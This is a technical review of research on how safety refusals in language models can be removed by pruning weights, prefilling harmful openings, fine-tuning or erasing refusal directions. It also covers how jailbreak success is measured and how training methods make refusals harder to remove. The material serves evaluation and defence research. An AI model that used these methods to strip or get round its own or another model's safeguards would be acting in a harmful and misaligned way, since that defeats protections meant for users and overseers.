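Orgad and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested pruned models with prompts full of invented harmful exchanges. They tried two scoring methods from earlier work on that attack. One, a phrase search, counted degenerate and off-topic text as successful jailbreaks. The other used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to check for harmful content, which a damaged model can produce by echoing its prompt. Neither reliably separated the pruned models from the originals, so they relied on StrongREJECT.

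Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed this scorer to measure how much a reply would help someone with a harmful goal. A language model judges whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a pruned model receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 5. Of the other 95 replies, 40 are incoherent, 30 are vague and 25 are usable. The vague replies each get 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing. These scores rescale to 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.375. The usable replies get 5 and 4, which average 0.875 after rescaling.

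| Replies (invented numbers) | Count | No refusal phrase | Harmful content | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incoherent | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Usable | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Average | | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The phrase search gives an attack success rate of 95%, even though only a quarter of the requests got a usable answer. The StrongREJECT average of 0.33 is also ambiguous, because 33 perfect answers and 67 refusals would give the same average. Publishing the number of replies of each kind would remove this ambiguity.

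The gap can be just as wide in practice. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

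Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase search, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model graded the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 of one model's replies, and 31 just translated the request back into English. Neither study tested pruned models, which fail in different ways, so one can't just subtract these gaps from Wei and colleagues' figures.

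Wei and colleagues' test with five sampled replies is especially easy to pass, since one garbled reply out of five is enough. If each reply has probability p of containing no refusal phrase, the chance that at least one of five does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

After Wei and colleagues removed 0.86% of the 7B model's weights, the success rate on this test was 0.89. A p of about 0.36 would produce that rate if all the requests were equally easy, but the average p must be higher if they vary. An unpruned model also fails given enough attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 plain harmful requests, and every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase. The success rate was 50% under the stricter grader.

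Orgad and colleagues provide the best check on the 2024 result, having applied Wei and colleagues' method to newer models. After pruning, a phrase search found refusals in 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 19% of Qwen 2.5 14B's, equivalent to attack success rates of 0.89 and 0.81. The average StrongREJECT scores were lower, at 0.78 and 0.64, so phrase matching overstated the harm, but most replies that didn't refuse must have been fairly specific and convincing. On HEx-PHI, a separate list of requests, three pruned models averaged 0.66 to 0.69 without any further attack.

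Removing refusals this way can therefore produce real harmful answers, not just broken text. It is less certain how many of the original Llama 2 replies were usable, because Wei and colleagues didn't grade them. The Llama 2 versions that failed to refuse about nine requests in ten also lost more benchmark accuracy than these newer models did.

### Accuracy above guessing

Wei and colleagues' utility score has a floor well above zero. Three of the six benchmarks (BoolQ, RTE and WinoGrande) offer two possible answers, and the other three (HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA) normally offer four. A model that guessed at random would average

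(3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.375

Pruning the top-scoring safety weights left the 7B model with an accuracy of about 0.35, which is no better than guessing.

The same floor changes how smaller losses look. The unpruned model scored 0.58, which is 0.205 above chance. A fall to 0.50 seems to cost 14% of its accuracy, but as a share of the margin above chance it costs

(0.58 − 0.50) / (0.58 − 0.375) = 0.08 / 0.205 ≈ 39%

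Wei and colleagues treat any accuracy above 0.5 as reasonable utility, so a model could lose well over a third of its measurable ability and still qualify. The table shows the calculation for four of their pruned 7B models.

| What they removed | Attack success, ordinary use | Accuracy | Margin above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.58 | none |
| 2.10% of weights | 0.70 | 0.53 | 24% |
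| 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.51 | 34% |
| 6 ranks | 0.71 | 0.58 | none |

The second and fourth rows have nearly the same attack success rate, but removing weights reduced the margin by about a quarter, while removing six ranks did not measurably reduce it. The six-rank case is much better evidence that a model can lose refusals without losing capability. Even in that case, the model refused 29 of the 100 requests in ordinary use. None of the 7B results in Wei and colleagues' tables has both an ordinary attack success rate above 0.9 and undamaged accuracy.

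Random guessing is only an approximate floor. Most correct answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model that always said yes would score above 0.5. Correcting for chance is still fairer than comparing raw accuracies, and it also applies to the results of Orgad and colleagues, who used the same six benchmarks. Pruning the harmful-generation weights lowered Llama's average from 0.63 to 0.58, a loss of 20% of its margin above chance, and Qwen 14B's from 0.66 to 0.62, a loss of 14%.

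### What multiple-choice tests miss

A model can do well on these benchmarks without writing a sentence, because the testing software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. Its score would stay the same even if it lost track of a long explanation or ignored an instruction to reply in a certain format.

Orgad and colleagues' data show that such an average can miss substantial losses. When they removed refusals with Wei and colleagues' method, the average on the six benchmarks fell by only 0.02 in both Llama and Qwen 14B. But perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.8 to 8.0 in Llama and from 5.2 to 6.7 in Qwen, and accuracy on free-response trivia questions fell by 0.05 in both. The same Qwen model also stopped recognising most harmful requests as harmful.

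The six benchmarks also contain no requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, so they couldn't detect that Llama began to refuse most harmless finance questions after Orgad and colleagues pruned it. Anyone who claims that pruning makes a model safer needs to test for such refusals, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score.

### The jailbreak tax

A model that has stopped refusing may still give worse answers than it otherwise could. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax and have measured it mainly for jailbreak prompts. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so any drop in quality had to come from lost ability rather than refusals. The jailbreaks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

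Harmful answers are hard to grade because a convincing one can be wrong or empty. Orgad and colleagues found that StrongREJECT could overrate pruned models that they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. When asked for a tool to write fake reviews, the unpruned model described the tool's design in detail and scored 0.95, while the pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description and scored 0.81. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model condemned the genocide and scored 0.47, higher than the 0.36 for the unpruned model, which wrote the praise.

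For these models, a second grader judged how useful each reply would be to a malicious user. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered text, changed the StrongREJECT instructions so that the grader rates how correct an answer is instead of how convincing. Correctness is closer to what matters, but grading it requires knowing the right answer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoid the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, applied jailbreaks, and marked the answers that came back. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is missing from those answers:

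tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

The second term excludes refusals, so a weak jailbreak doesn't look like a loss of ability. In one version of the test, researchers reworded school mathematics problems to mention dangerous things such as bombs. They kept only the problems the model could solve when these were replaced with something harmless, such as unicorns. Some jailbreaks barely lowered accuracy, but others, which rewrote the request heavily, lowered accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, even though they got past refusals just as well.

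Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length. Across all five models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. A pruning study that tests only recall could therefore miss much of the damage.

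These percentages don't carry over directly to pruning. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, the model had to decode a cipher, and the weaker models often failed at that. A pruned model reads the request as written, but it answers every request with damaged weights. Nikolić and colleagues' design would suit pruning well. Researchers could train a model to refuse mathematics, prune it so that it stops refusing, and see how many problems it still gets right.

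### What a convincing study would report

A convincing pruning study must at least grade harmfulness, use open-ended tests of utility, include matched random controls, test harms that weren't used to choose the weights, and cover several model families. The table compares the two studies that make the strongest claims about separable weights.

| Requirement | Wei and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues |
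|---|---|---|
| Graded harmfulness | No, refusal phrases only | Yes, StrongREJECT, with a second grader in one experiment |
| Open-ended utility | No, six multiple-choice tests | Yes, including instructions, code and mathematics |
| Matched random control | Partly, in a separate experiment on the least safety-relevant weights | Yes, matched by matrix and weight size |
| Held-out harms | No, different requests from the same list | Yes, a second list and transfer between kinds of harm |
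| Several model families | No, Llama 2 only | Yes, mainly Llama and Qwen |

Held-out test requests should not closely resemble the requests used to choose which weights to prune. Wei and colleagues took both sets from AdvBench, which is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520. A test request can therefore have close copies in the set used to choose the weights.

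Some doubt remains even when a study meets all five points. Orgad and colleagues used the StrongREJECT classifier both to choose how much to prune and to score the results, which could favour models whose replies it happens to score as less harmful than they are. Using one grader to choose the settings and another to score the results would reduce that risk.

Other studies meet some of the requirements. Ponkshe and colleagues graded harmfulness on a five-point scale, compared their subspaces with random ones and used Llama and Qwen models, but they measured utility mainly with school mathematics. Elluru and colleagues separated refusals, compliance and gibberish and pruned ten random groups of components, though only in one model. Hasan and colleagues sorted replies into three grades and tested three models, but they didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

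## Does sparse safety explain why fine-tuning undoes it?

Fine-tuning can remove refusals quickly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Harmless data can also weaken refusals. Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might have these effects because so few weights are safety-critical. If so, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should protect refusals. Freezing them gave little protection in Wei and colleagues' own test, although several later studies report that it works.

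### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers use "shallow" for at least three properties of safety training. Refusals may depend on few weights, which is the property pruning studies test. Training may mainly change the first words of a reply, so that a model continues a harmful answer once it has started one. Training may also suppress a harmful ability without erasing it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) groups several such findings as evidence that alignment is "fundamentally shallow", but none of these properties implies the others.

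Safety can depend on very few weights without being confined to the first words of a reply. If a single weight carried a warning signal to the output at every word, deleting it would end all refusals, but with it in place the model could still stop halfway through a harmful answer. Safety could also be spread across many weights yet affect only the opening. A hundred thousand weights might each slightly raise the chance that a reply to a harmful request starts with "I cannot". Pruning a few of them would have almost no effect, but supplying a different opening would bypass them all.

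A refusal that uses few weights or acts only on the first word may or may not be blocking a harmful ability. A model trained on text with all dangerous chemistry removed could still learn to refuse chemistry questions, using few weights and acting only on the first word. Without the refusal, it would just answer badly. A refusal that does block a harmful ability could also depend on many weights and check every sentence.

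*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly argues that finding refusal in a few components suggests that some refusal behaviour is modular, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### The first words of a reply

Qi and colleagues tested models on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests by default, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B's base model, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn from their training text to continue such an opening with a refusal, so safety training could make a model look safe just by teaching it the opening.

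To see whether training really does this, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of the chat and base models at each position. The two differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. The reason this can hide a problem is visible in how the probability of a harmful answer breaks down:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

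Suppose a base model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and, given that token, the rest with probability 0.9. It then produces the whole answer with probability 0.81. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the product is 0.0009 and the model seems safe. But someone who supplies the first token still gets the rest with probability 0.9. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's attack success rate was 42.1%, and when they supplied 40, it was 57.0%.

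Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People don't write example replies that begin harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could be penalized for continuing.

The same pattern helps explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, and unlikely tokens have a high loss (−log p). A token with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5. Qi and colleagues found that the loss, the gradient and the resulting change in the model were all largest at the opening tokens. This explanation doesn't depend on how many weights the model uses to refuse.

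They tested this by fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities, strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The penalty reduced performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

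The penalty preserved refusals even though it leaves every weight free to change, which suggests that the start of the reply needs protecting rather than any particular set of weights. The penalty is useful only to a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, since anyone who has downloaded a model can leave it out.

### Freezing the safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues tried to protect the weights that scored highest on their refusal data by freezing them during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The table shows attack success rates in ordinary use, where an attack counts as successful if the response contains no refusal phrases.

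| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19.2% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The second row is the most informative. The pruning that disabled refusals removed weights from roughly the top 5% by safety score, so freezing the top 9.6% should have covered nearly all of them. Freezing them made no difference, even when the model was fine-tuned on only ten examples. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't need to change these weights to stop the model from refusing.

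Freezing 67% of the weights helped with ten examples, but that may have little to do with safety. A model with two-thirds of its weights fixed changes less under any training, and ten examples provide little training. Freezing a random 67% would show whether the choice of weights mattered. With 100 examples, the drop from 0.94 to 0.89 is five requests out of 100, which could be chance.

Wei and colleagues infer that fine-tuning may create new routes around the frozen weights. A toy example shows how. Suppose a model refuses whenever

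2 × harm + w × 1 > 1

where harm is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and w starts at 0. A harmful request gives 2, so the model refuses. Now freeze the 2 and fine-tune on harmless requests with helpful answers. Each example pushes the total down, to make complying even more likely, and the only way to lower it is to lower w. Once w reaches −1.5, a harmful request gives 0.5 and the model complies. The frozen weight still responds to harm exactly as before. In fact, harmless examples would never have changed it, because the harm input is 0 on all of them.

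This result rules out the simplest link between sparsity and fragility, that fine-tuning undoes refusals by damaging a few crucial weights. Wei and colleagues offer a looser explanation, that fine-tuning can easily bypass a sparse mechanism. Freezing experiments can't test this explanation, because freezing should fail if it is right and succeed if the simpler one is, so either outcome would count as evidence that sparsity matters. A better test would compare models whose sets of safety-critical weights differ in size and see whether those with smaller sets lose their refusals sooner.

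### Studies in which protection helped

Li and Kim (2024) propose in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that safety training teaches an unsafe model to make one choice, whether to fulfil a request or refuse it. Because this only requires sorting requests into two classes, it should need few components. They divide a model's units into those that matter for safety alone, for utility alone, for both and for neither. In their account, fine-tuning weakens safety because some units that had supported refusals take up the new task instead.

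Li and Kim report that freezing about 7.5% of the components let models keep their safety while learning from Alpaca and Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. They also found that about 20% of the units in a pretrained model were redundant, and that safety training could use these with little loss of other abilities.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the 2025 study behind the SafeLayer method, reports that freezing the middle layers it selects preserved safety during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the step that sets the exact boundaries of these layers, but freezing may work well enough with rough boundaries.

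Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, tested the safety neurons (rows and columns) that their SafeNeuron method selects. Switching off these neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised Llama 2's average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off as many random neurons raised it to 6.0%. When they trained only the safety neurons of the Llama 2 base model on 50 examples of refusals, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 98.8% to 5.3%.

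Their method only partly protected against later fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2's rate was 41% without protection and 26% with it. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 79% and 41%. Li and colleagues cite this study as a success for freezing, but its method instead strengthens refusals beforehand, using only safety neurons that general tasks don't also use, so that later training is less likely to disturb them.

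*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It reports that protecting the safety-critical weights limited the loss of safety to 1% after 1,000 steps of instruction training on several tasks.

| Study | What it protected | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights, up to 67% | 10 to 100 everyday examples | Most refusals lost from 50 examples |
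| Li and Kim | About 7.5% of components | Alpaca and Dolly | Safety kept |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neurons used for safety but not general tasks | School mathematics | Attack success of 26% instead of 41% in Llama 2 |
| *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* | Safety-critical weights | 1,000 steps on several tasks | Safety fell by at most 1% |

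### Why the results differ

Training length can't be the whole explanation, because protection held for 1,000 steps in one study and failed after a few dozen examples in another. The amount of damage fine-tuning does without protection probably matters more. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K with no protection, and its attack success rate rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues report 41% for the same model and problems, but they searched replies for keywords, while Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge them. Their training settings may have differed too. A protection method can look very good when an unprotected model would have lost almost no safety.

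The narrowness of the fine-tuning data could also matter. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that narrower data pulls a model more strongly back towards its state before safety training. It also cites evidence that overfitting to a narrow set can destroy refusals even when every example is harmless. Wei and colleagues used very narrow sets of 10 or 100 examples, so their test may have been unusually damaging. Within their experiment, though, more examples did more harm, presumably because they also meant more training.

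The studies also froze different parts of the model. Wei and colleagues froze weights scattered through every matrix, which left other weights in the same matrices free to cancel their effect, as w does in the toy example. A fully frozen layer always gives the same output for the same input. This makes the frozen weights harder to bypass, but not impossible, because fine-tuning can still change the layer's input and how later layers use its output.

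How the safety neurons are chosen may matter as well. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a later version of Chen and colleagues' work on safety neurons, tested neurons that Wei's and Zhao's methods had identified by the effect of removing them. Copying those neurons' values from a safer model into an unaligned one did not make the unaligned model safe. These neurons may be necessary for refusals without being sufficient, and it isn't obvious whether a developer should freeze the necessary neurons or the sufficient ones.

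Testing all these methods on one model, with the same fine-tuning data and the same test, would settle much of the disagreement. Each method would need a control that freezes the same number of randomly chosen weights. Measuring how well the model learned the new task would also help, since a method that blocks all learning would preserve refusals too.

### A gate in front of intact abilities

The idea that training can bypass a mechanism came from research on training models to behave better. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied how DPO affects a model that learned toxic language in pretraining. According to Orgad and colleagues, the study found that DPO bypassed the toxicity without erasing it, and that changing the model's internal activations could bring it back. Wei and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that fine-tuning bypasses refusals. If both are right, fine-tuning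 undoes safety training by the same means that safety training uses to suppress harmful behaviour.

In newer work, Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful generation, then largely restored harmful answers by fine-tuning the models on 30 harmful examples. Thirty examples can't teach a model much about malware, fraud and violence, so most of the harmful knowledge must have survived the pruning.

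The recovery was incomplete. The second grader rated how useful the replies would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. After the same fine-tuning, each of the three unpruned models had a median score of 9, while the pruned models gave more replies that scored between 1 and 4. Some of these low-scoring replies had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable content. The missing content may have been lost, or 30 examples may have been too few to restore it.

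This experiment is about what pruning leaves behind, so it is only indirect evidence about safety training. More direct evidence is that models give specific harmful answers once pruning removes their refusals. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training builds a refusal gate "without modifying the underlying capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with their other main claim, that alignment reorganises harmful generation into fewer weights. The two claims are compatible only if "capabilities" means what the model can do, not how its weights do it.

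A model can also keep the ability to refuse after fine-tuning makes it comply with harmful requests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of alignment that mainly changes which words a model chooses. Fine-tuning raised one model's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%, and adding the extracted part back restored safety with no further training. We would expect quick changes in either direction if fine-tuning mostly switches behaviours on and off.

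A model's internal signal that text is harmful also seems to persist while the model is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of such an answer, then reads the model's activations there. The signal at the marker becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. It is much weaker at the answer's ordinary words, which may be why the model keeps answering.

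### Whether deeper training helps

If safety training affects only the first few words of a reply because of the examples it uses, different examples should extend its effect further into the reply. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these together with ordinary instructions, and attacks became much less successful.

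| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general quality fell slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against an older model to 49.5%. The first two rows are the least surprising, because the training included harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. The gains against adversarial strings and varied sampling are better evidence that depth itself helps, because the training did not include those attacks.

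Preference training can have a similar effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference pairs in stages instead of all at once, and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO in all three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models were also more robust to attacks that supply the start of the answer.

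Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, attribute shallow safety alignment to the assumption that a model learning to refuse will also learn to judge safety without being taught to. They instead train that judgement as a separate task, and the model uses it to assess both the request and its own reply as it writes.

Fine-tuning can still undo safety training that acts on more of the reply. Qi and colleagues' deeper model kept its refusals better than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Harmful data still broke it, though often less completely. Ji and colleagues proposed a theory in 2025 that offers one possible reason. As *Beyond Safe Data* describes it, fine-tuning erodes what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one, so the model drifts back towards its pretraining. Safety data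 is tiny compared with pretraining data, however many words of each reply it covers. *Beyond Safe Data* therefore proposes including safety material in pretraining.

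## Can safety training be made harder to remove?

Qi and colleagues made refusals more durable by training a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Several papers from 2026 instead try to make refusals depend on more of the network. They assume that refusals depend on a few neurons or directions because of how models are currently trained, and that different training could change this. It is much harder to make the resulting models comply with harmful requests by pruning them. There is far less evidence that they resist fine-tuning, and anyone who can prune a model can usually fine-tune it too.

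### Training a model without its usual way of refusing

Ordinary safety training does little to build a backup for the neurons that produce refusals. Suppose a model refuses with probability p = σ(z), where z is a score the network computes. The loss on a refusal is −log p, and raising z lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. Once a few neurons have brought p to 0.99, that rate is only 0.01, so training barely strengthens refusals anywhere else. If someone switches those neurons off during training and p falls to 0.05, the rate rises to 0.95, which is 95 times as large, and training can only raise z through the parts of the network that are still on.

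Most of the new methods use this effect. They find the parts of the model that produce refusals, disable them, and train the model until it refuses without them. They then switch those parts back on, so the finished model should have both its old way of refusing and a new one.

*SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version. It identifies the safety neurons, freezes them, and trains the rest of the model with preference optimization. The frozen neurons keep working during this training, so the model can still use them to refuse and has less need for replacements. This defence is unrelated to the selection method of the same name that Li and colleagues tested.

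Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, freeze nothing. When the model reads a harmful request, they set the values of the selected neurons to zero for the start of the reply and train it to refuse anyway. When it reads a harmless request, they leave the neurons on and train it to match the original model's answer. The total loss is

L = λ₁ · (loss on refusals, neurons off) + λ₂ · (difference from the original model on harmless answers)

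where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The method needs only about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples.

### Freezing compared with masking

Ying and colleagues tested ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They pruned the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then sent each model 313 harmful requests. They combined a classifier with a search for refusal phrases to identify successful attacks.

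The researchers searched for safety neurons again in the defended model, as a real attacker would, instead of reusing the list from training. They did this because a test on the old list would miss a defence that had only moved refusals to another small group of neurons. Pruning led to between 80 and 279 successful attacks per model before the defence, and between 1 and 44 after it.

The table shows nine of the ten models. "Safety training alone" means preference optimization without any freezing.

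| Model | No defence | Safety training alone | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 253 | 175 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 260 | 203 | 151 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 265 | 131 | 114 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 236 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 261 | 142 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma 7B | 210 | 23 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 1 |

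Freezing helped a lot in Qwen 14B, but it added almost nothing to safety training alone in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma. Masking worked better than freezing in every model shown except Gemma, as expected if training builds a replacement mainly when one is needed.

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Ying and colleagues took the middle two from the SafeNeuron paper and measured the outer two themselves. Measurements of the same model can differ a lot. For example, Ying and colleagues found 236 successes for the undefended Llama 3.2 3B, while a later paper whose other figures match SafeNeuron's gives 176.

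Their own controls are better evidence. They repeated the training with no mask, and again with a mask covering the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 253 | 236 | 260 |
| No mask | 220 | 120 | 225 |
| Random mask | 209 | 103 | 217 |
| Mask on safety neurons | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Pruning still easily removes refusals from these models after more refusal training, or after training to cope with random damage. Nearly all the improvement comes from disabling the neurons that carry refusals while the model trains. This is the strongest support for the view that refusals are concentrated in a few neurons because of how developers train models, and that this concentration is not a fixed property of refusals.

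Removing the part of the loss that protects harmless answers left the defence about as effective against pruning, but refusal phrases then appeared in 27 to 73 of 100 replies to school mathematics problems, compared with none under the full method. Mathematics problems don't look dangerous, so this result is little evidence of how the full method handles harmless requests that do. Ying and colleagues don't report testing such requests.

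The effect on general ability varies by model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 59.7% to 63.8% in Qwen 3B but fell from 33.2% to 26.5% in Gemma, a relative drop of about a fifth.

Ying and colleagues also pruned increasing amounts of the defended Llama 3.2 1B. When they removed up to 2% of the candidate neurons, at most 11 attacks succeeded and every reply was valid text. At 5%, 18 attacks succeeded, but only 213 of the 313 replies were valid. At 10%, no replies were valid, yet the classifier still counted 16 successes, so some of the successes at 5% may also be gibberish. Pruning seems to destroy the model's ability to write before it removes its refusals.

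### Removing neurons gradually

*Addition by Subtraction* disables safety neurons a few at a time. It ranks them by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, freezes them all, and prunes the top group. It then trains the model with DPO, prunes the next group, and repeats these two steps until it has pruned every neuron on the original list. Finally, it restores the pruned neurons.

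Safety neurons are removed gradually because removing them all at once takes away most of the model's refusals and some of its general ability, so training has to rebuild from a damaged model. A comparison on Gemma 2 2B supports this. The scores below are StrongREJECT averages, from 0 to 1, after a pruning attack.

| How the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B | Score after pruning |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 |
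| DPO with no pruning | 0.52 |
| DPO while pruning random neurons | 0.50 |
| DPO with all safety neurons removed at the start | 0.38 |
| DPO while removing safety neurons gradually | 0.23 |

As in the Mask2Shield controls, pruning random neurons during training was hardly better than pruning none.

The study tested four models against two pruning attacks that choose neurons differently, and against the removal of a refusal direction. It also used ten kinds of jailbreak prompt, such as role-play and appeals to authority. The final column gives the average share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled under the jailbreak prompts, and the other columns give StrongREJECT scores.

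| Model | Pruning attack also used to build the defence | Other pruning attack | Refusal direction erased | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

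The scores in the first column are the strictest because they count only the most harmful of five replies to each request, one from each round of pruning. Tripling the number of rounds raised these scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

The model became more resistant to having a refusal direction erased, even though the training did not involve directions. This suggests that the model did more than learn to evade one method of finding neurons. The jailbreak results also suggest this, but DPO on safety data could account for part of them, and the study tested its no-pruning control only against a pruning attack.

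General ability changed little. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points, and scores on TruthfulQA rose by 9 to 14. The refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous stayed between 1% and 4%. But the training data included 150 requests from the same collection as the 100 test requests, so the rate might be higher for unfamiliar requests.

### Several independent refusal directions

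In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that current models are fail-open, like a lock that opens when its power fails, rather than fail-closed, like one that stays shut. Several directions affect refusals, but they argue that erasing one is enough to make a model comply because the others don't act as backups.

Their method works in rounds. In each round they find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, add it to a list, and erase every direction on the list while training the model to refuse. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, each activation h becomes

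h − QQᵀh

which contains nothing along any of them. As in Mask2Shield, a second part of the loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

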